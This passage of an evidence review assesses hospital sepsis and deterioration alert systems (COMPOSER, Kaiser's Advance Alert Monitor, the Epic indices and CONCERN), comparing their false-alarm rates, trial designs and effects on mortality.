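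The reported specificities allow a fairer comparison. The table applies them to 1,000 patient-hours, 30 of them septic, and assumes that both models catch 79% of the septic hours, as COMPOSER did:

| | Plain network | COMPOSER |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 67.0% | 90.7% |
| Correct alarms | 24 | 24 |
| False alarms | 320 | 90 |
| Positive predictive value | 7% | 21% |

By this count, COMPOSER roughly tripled the positive predictive value, although about four in five alarms were still false. False alarms fell by 72% instead of 85%. Part of that gap probably arises because the denominator of the published false-alarm rate includes all hours, even those COMPOSER did not score.

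Shashikumar and colleagues credit the fall in false alarms to the indeterminate label, but the label probably accounts for only part of it, because the plain network also lacked COMPOSER's weighting of old measurements. COMPOSER labeled about a quarter of the non-septic hours in intensive care indeterminate. If the plain network's false alarms had been spread evenly over all non-septic hours, the label would have removed only about a quarter of them. It could have removed more if unfamiliar patients tended to get falsely high scores, which is plausible. Running the same network with and without the conformal step would test the label's effect directly.

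Some of COMPOSER's false alarms may still have been useful. About half were for patients who, within 72 hours, met at least one of six other conditions, such as having an infection without organ damage or needing a ventilator.

### Deaths before and after the alerts

UCSD introduced COMPOSER in two emergency departments in December 2022. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, studied 6,217 patients with sepsis, 5,065 from the 23 months before the launch and 1,152 from the five months after.

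The alert appeared when the nurse opened the patient's chart. It listed the main reasons for the score and offered three answers: no infection suspected, sepsis treatment already in progress, or "will notify MD immediately". The first answer silenced the alert for 8 hours and the other two for 12. The departments had about 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse. Nurses chose to notify a doctor in about 55% of cases and closed only 5.9% of alerts without answering.

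The share of septic patients who died in hospital fell from 10.3% to 9.5%. The reported reduction of 1.9 percentage points is larger because it compares 9.5% with a statistical model's estimate of 11.4% for the same months without COMPOSER. The model adjusted for the season, patient numbers, COVID-19 and how ill the patients were. The alerts ran from December to April, and sepsis patients tend to do worse in winter, so some rise in deaths was likely. But the predicted rise from 10.3% to 11.4% accounts for more than half of the estimated benefit. The observed rate was only just below the estimate's 95% interval of 9.8% to 13.0%, and the fall was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals.

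The number of alerts is another reason for caution. In the earlier tests, about 20% of emergency-department alerts were correct. If that share held after the launch, about 47 alerts a month were for patients with sepsis, while the departments treated about 240 such patients a month. Over the whole period, at most about 225 patients with sepsis would have had an alert. Boussina and colleagues estimate that 22 more patients survived. For the alerts alone to explain this, about one in ten of the patients with sepsis who had an alert would have had to survive because of it. That is hard to believe given an expected death rate of 11.4%, unless these patients were much sicker than average or the launch also improved care for patients who had no alert.

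Boussina and colleagues suggest that faster treatment explains the benefit. Patients received antibiotics sooner when the nurse chose to notify a doctor. But nurses probably did this for patients who clearly looked infected, whom doctors would have treated sooner anyway. The share of patients who received the full recommended set of sepsis treatments rose from 48.3% to 53.4%, which is better evidence that care changed. The study didn't measure harms such as unnecessary antibiotics in patients without sepsis.

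None of these results can isolate the effect of abstaining. There were no COMPOSER alerts before the launch, and every alert after it came from the complete system. Nurses also had training and regular feedback, which could have made them more watchful for sepsis. To measure what abstention adds, a hospital would need to randomise patients or units between versions of COMPOSER with and without the conformal step. The nurses in this study saw only alerts, so they couldn't tell an hour that COMPOSER had left unscored from one with a low score.

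### A second check for uncertain scores

A later version of COMPOSER gathers more information when its score is uncertain. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) defines scores from 0.5 to 0.75 as uncertain. For a patient in this range, a language model searches the clinical notes for signs of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it. Separate calculators then rank the possible diagnoses. The system raises an alarm only if severe sepsis is among the top five and the language model also finds a suspicion of bacterial infection. Scores above 0.75 trigger an alarm without this check.

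The table compares this version with the original COMPOSER, which raised an alarm at 0.6. The first group consists of 1,746 past emergency visits, and the second of 754 visits after the new version went live:

| | Past visits, original | Past visits, with notes | Live visits, original | Live visits, with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 72.9% | 72.1% | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 22.6% | 52.9% | 25.1% | 58.2% |
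| False alarms per patient-hour | 0.037 | 0.0087 | 0.034 | 0.0086 |

Here false alarms fell by about three-quarters while sensitivity barely changed, so the positive predictive value more than doubled. Two clinicians reviewed 50 of the remaining false alarms and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time.

Of these systems, this one comes closest to the "uncertain, remeasure or review" output, although software does the review. It suggests that an uncertain result is most useful when it prompts a search for facts the first model lacked. The study measured the quality of the alerts, so it doesn't show whether patients did better.

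### Four other programmes

Kaiser Permanente, a large American health provider, introduced a system called Advance Alert Monitor in 21 Californian hospitals, one group at a time, between 2016 and 2019. Kaiser Permanente's *Real-time alerts associated with lower mortality* (2020) describes the results. Two other evaluations cover the Epic Deterioration Index, a score from 0 to 100 included in Epic's hospital software. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo and colleagues, 2024) covers its use in four units of one academic hospital, and RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reports on its use for 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 New Jersey hospitals. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes a fourth evaluation, a randomised trial of CONCERN.

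The table compares the four. A rapid response team is a group with critical-care skills that comes to patients who are getting worse on a ward:

| Programme | Comparison | Who receives the warning | Main result | Related workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser | Patients above the threshold, with and without live alerts | Off-site nurses, who contact a rapid response team if needed | 15.8% died within 30 days, against 20.4% | Intensive-care admissions 17.7%, against 20.9% |
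| Epic index, one hospital | Patients just above and just below the threshold | Nurses and doctors, who follow a shared procedure | Escalations of care 10.4 percentage points lower | Part of the main result |
| Epic index, 11 hospitals | Before and after | Rapid response team | Deaths fell from 23.1% to 18.6% | Stays with a team call rose from 25.3% to 37.5% |
| CONCERN | 74 randomised hospital units | The care team, through a colour-coded score | 0.55% died in hospital, against 0.95% | Intensive-care transfers up about 25% |

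The death rates differ so much mainly because the first three programmes studied patients already scored as high-risk, while the CONCERN trial included nearly everyone admitted to its units.

Kaiser's comparison is stronger than a simple before-and-after study because the hospitals started using the alerts at different times, which makes it easier to separate the alerts' effect from general trends. It also used the same score to select the 15,487 patients who triggered live alerts and the 28,462 who would have triggered one if the system had been running. The unadjusted death rate was 23% lower with live alerts, but the reported reduction is 16%, so differences between the two groups probably explain some of the unadjusted difference.

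Gallo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design. Suppose an alert goes out at a score of 60. Patients with scores of 59 and 61 are almost equally ill, but only the second group has alerts, so a sudden difference in outcomes at 60 is probably due to the alerts. This is more convincing than comparing all patients who had alerts with all who didn't. But the design uses few patients, 963 of the 9,938 admitted, and its result applies only to those near the threshold. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from a reduction of 0.8 percentage points to one of 20.1.

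The meaning of that reduction is also uncertain, because an escalation could be a call to the rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. If an alert leads a nurse and a doctor to discuss the patient early, they may not need to call the team, even if the patient's condition is no better. Hakimzada, a hospital doctor who reviewed the study, notes that deaths did not fall. In data from before the launch, about 20% of the patients whom the model would have flagged deteriorated within 6 to 18 hours, according to an interview in Medical Xpress (2024).

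RWJBarnabas Health set out to increase calls to the team and succeeded. Its software recalculates the score every 15 minutes and notifies the team when a patient reaches the highest category, which is 60 or above according to Becker's Hospital Review. The odds of death were 18% lower than before after adjustment for differences in risk, and 24% lower without adjustment. If the adjusted figure is right and the programme caused all of the reduction, then for every 100 high-risk stays, about 12 more included a team call and three fewer ended in death. That would be four extra calls for each life saved, which would be well worth the work.

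A before-and-after comparison can't establish that the programme caused the fall in the death rate among high-risk patients. The score determined who counted as high-risk, so if nurses recorded vital signs more often after the launch, the software might have picked up more patients with brief, mild problems. That would have lowered the group's death rate without saving any lives. RWJBarnabas Health credits staff training and greater awareness as well as the alerts.

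CONCERN provides the strongest evidence of the four because researchers randomly assigned whole hospital units to use it. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the trial covered about 60,000 admissions in two health systems, and one death was avoided for every 250 patients. The trial team's adjusted estimate is a 35.6% lower risk of death. The trial excluded transplant and cancer units, according to CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus.

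CONCERN's model uses signs that nurses are worried, such as how often and when they assess a patient, to give each patient an hourly green, yellow or red score. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* explains that nurses record their concerns throughout the chart but that others rarely read these notes. CONCERN can therefore help even if it detects only what the nurse already suspects, because it passes the suspicion on to doctors.

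With CONCERN, more patients went to intensive care but fewer died. Many studies count a transfer to intensive care as a bad outcome, but here it may often have been the right response to an early warning. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial's reduction in length of stay was corrected from 11.2% to 4%.

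### Poor accuracy and late alerts

The Epic Sepsis Model performed worse in outside studies than in its developer's own tests. Epic reported a score of 0.76 to 0.83 for how well the model ranks patients by risk. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three outside studies with 922,754 patients and found a score of 0.65. Scores at individual sites ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. In one study at the University of Michigan, the alerts caught 33% of patients with sepsis, and 12% of alerts were correct.

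Chan and colleagues found a much higher ranking score, 0.826, for Epic's sepsis score at NewYork-Presbyterian. Hospitals may use different versions of the software, define sepsis differently and treat different types of patients, so each needs to test the model on its own records.

The Epic Deterioration Index did better. Patel and colleagues found a combined score of 0.79 across seven studies, close to Epic's own 0.80, but individual results ranged from 0.63 to 0.85. At a threshold of 60, one study at UCSD found a sensitivity of 30% and a positive predictive value of 16%. If the index performed similarly at RWJBarnabas, it missed most of the patients who deteriorated, and about five in six of its alerts were false. The programme could still have saved lives, and a visit from the team is a small burden compared with a death.

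A sepsis alert can also be correct but too late. Shashikumar and colleagues' 2021 paper compared COMPOSER with Epic's sepsis alert in UCSD's emergency department, taking the time of suspicion from orders for blood cultures and antibiotics:

| | Epic's alert | COMPOSER |
|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value | 35.9% | 20.8% |
| Median time before clinicians suspected infection | 0.1 hours | 1.0 hours |
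| Median time before the order for antibiotics | 0.6 hours | 2.1 hours |

Epic's alert had the higher positive predictive value, but its median warning was only six minutes, and a quarter of its alerts came at least 54 minutes after clinicians first suspected infection. Such alerts are often correct because the patient is already visibly ill. Shashikumar and colleagues point out that they can also be correct because the model uses information about treatment. In intensive care, Epic's median warning was 3.5 hours, compared with 8.4 hours for COMPOSER.

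COMPOSER's developers made these comparisons at a hospital where they had trained it, so the results probably favour it. Timing still matters for forecast vital signs, since some alerts in Zhao's study also came only after hypotension had started.

### What the reviews of 2026 found

Randomised trials have not yet shown that predictive alerts generally save lives. Yin and colleagues found 28 trials outside intensive care and included six in their main analysis of deaths. With alerts from predictive models, the odds of death were 1.22 times those with standard care, but the 95% interval runs from 0.61 to 2.31, so the true effect could be a large benefit or a large harm. Yin and colleagues rate their confidence in this result as very low.

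The six trials together had only 13,716 patients or admissions, far fewer than CONCERN alone. The main analysis excludes CONCERN because that trial mixed intensive care with ordinary wards and didn't report a separate result for the wards. CoMET, which is included, has a serious flaw. Staff tended to move patients who seemed sicker into beds where the risk display was on, which would make the display look harmful.

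The same review found no clear effect of simple rule-based alerts or continuous monitoring on deaths. The odds ratios were 0.91 and 0.70, again with wide intervals. No trial has compared the three approaches directly, so the review can't show whether a predictive model is better than a simple score.

Other evidence suggests that a simple score may do as well. *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, a review from January 2026, combined 11 studies and found 21% lower odds of death after hospitals introduced NEWS or NEWS2, similar to the 18% at RWJBarnabas. The reduction is uncertain because eight of the studies were before-and-after studies without a comparison group, and their results varied widely. But if deaths fall by similar amounts whether hospitals introduce a paper chart or a machine-learning model, the model itself may not be the main cause. *Efficiency of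 Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations*, an overview of earlier reviews, describes the evidence on deaths as mixed.

Adding a comparison group can change a study's result. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes an evaluation by Verma and colleagues in which deaths fell after a machine-learning system was introduced. When they allowed for changes in a comparison group over the same period, their estimate of the system's effect was imprecise and compatible with no effect. The same review describes a trial by Scott and colleagues that found no material effect on sepsis outcomes.

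Selecting patients by how staff responded can also bias a comparison. In a study of TREWS, another sepsis system, the death rate was 18.7% lower among patients whose alerts a clinician confirmed within three hours than among those whose alerts took longer to confirm. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* points out that clinicians may respond faster when a patient is clearly infected or the shift is well staffed. Either condition could affect survival even if the alert had no effect.

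Some results are more favourable. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a randomised trial with 15,965 patients in which software analysed the heart's electrical signal and alerted doctors to patients at high risk of death. The trial met its primary outcome. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* reports that patients in units with live alerts were less likely to die within 30 days than those in units where the alerts were switched off, but the hospital hadn't assigned the units at random. Alerts can probably save lives in some hospitals, but a hospital can't assume that any particular system will.

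### What the successful programmes share

The programmes with good results mostly gave the warning to someone with the time and authority to act on it. At Kaiser, remote nurses first check each alert against the patient's record, so bedside staff hear only about patients who seem to need a visit. RWJBarnabas sends its alerts to the rapid response team instead of the bedside nurse or the patient's doctor. UCSD chose bedside nurses because they open charts often, whereas an emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients and might not open the right chart in time. Three different recipients appear to have worked, so the choice of recipient may matter less than making one person or team responsible.

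The person who received the alert also had a definite task. Kaiser's response team does a structured assessment, then agrees on a plan with the patient's doctor. At UCSD, the nurse could choose one of three answers and message the doctor from the alert itself. CONCERN is a partial exception, because staff saw a colour-coded score and used their own judgement. Its good results show that hospitals don't always need a fixed response to every warning.

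Several hospitals tested and adjusted their systems before relying on them. At UCSD, doctors reviewed COMPOSER's output in real time before nurses saw any alerts, and the team adjusted the model in response. After launch, they checked its sensitivity and positive predictive value every two weeks. RWJBarnabas reduced the number of alerts after finding its first version too sensitive, and tried the system at one hospital before extending it to the other ten.

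These efforts kept the workload low. With 1.65 alerts per nurse per month and a positive predictive value of 20%, a nurse at UCSD would see about 1.3 false alerts a month. By contrast, the monitors in Drew and colleagues' study sounded 187 alarms per bed per day. Rare alerts are easier to take seriously, even when most are false, so the UCSD results don't show how nurses would respond to a vital-sign forecast that raised several alerts per shift.

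These features may not have caused the good results. Hospitals are more likely to publish successes, and programmes that failed may have had the same features. Yin and colleagues note that the trials in their review did not randomise how alerts fitted into staff routines, so the trials can't show whether that fit matters more than the model's accuracy. A hospital could test this by sending the same alerts to bedside nurses in some units and to a response team in others.

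The same kind of trial could test whether reporting uncertainty helps. A page from Duke's deterioration system gives the patient's record number and bed, the words "HIGH risk of deterioration in the next 12 hours" and the time of the calculation. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation counted 3,966 such pages for 1,437 hospital stays, or nearly three per stay. Duke could add a calibrated probability to the pages in half of its units, then compare how quickly nurses in each group reach the patients who go on to deteriorate.
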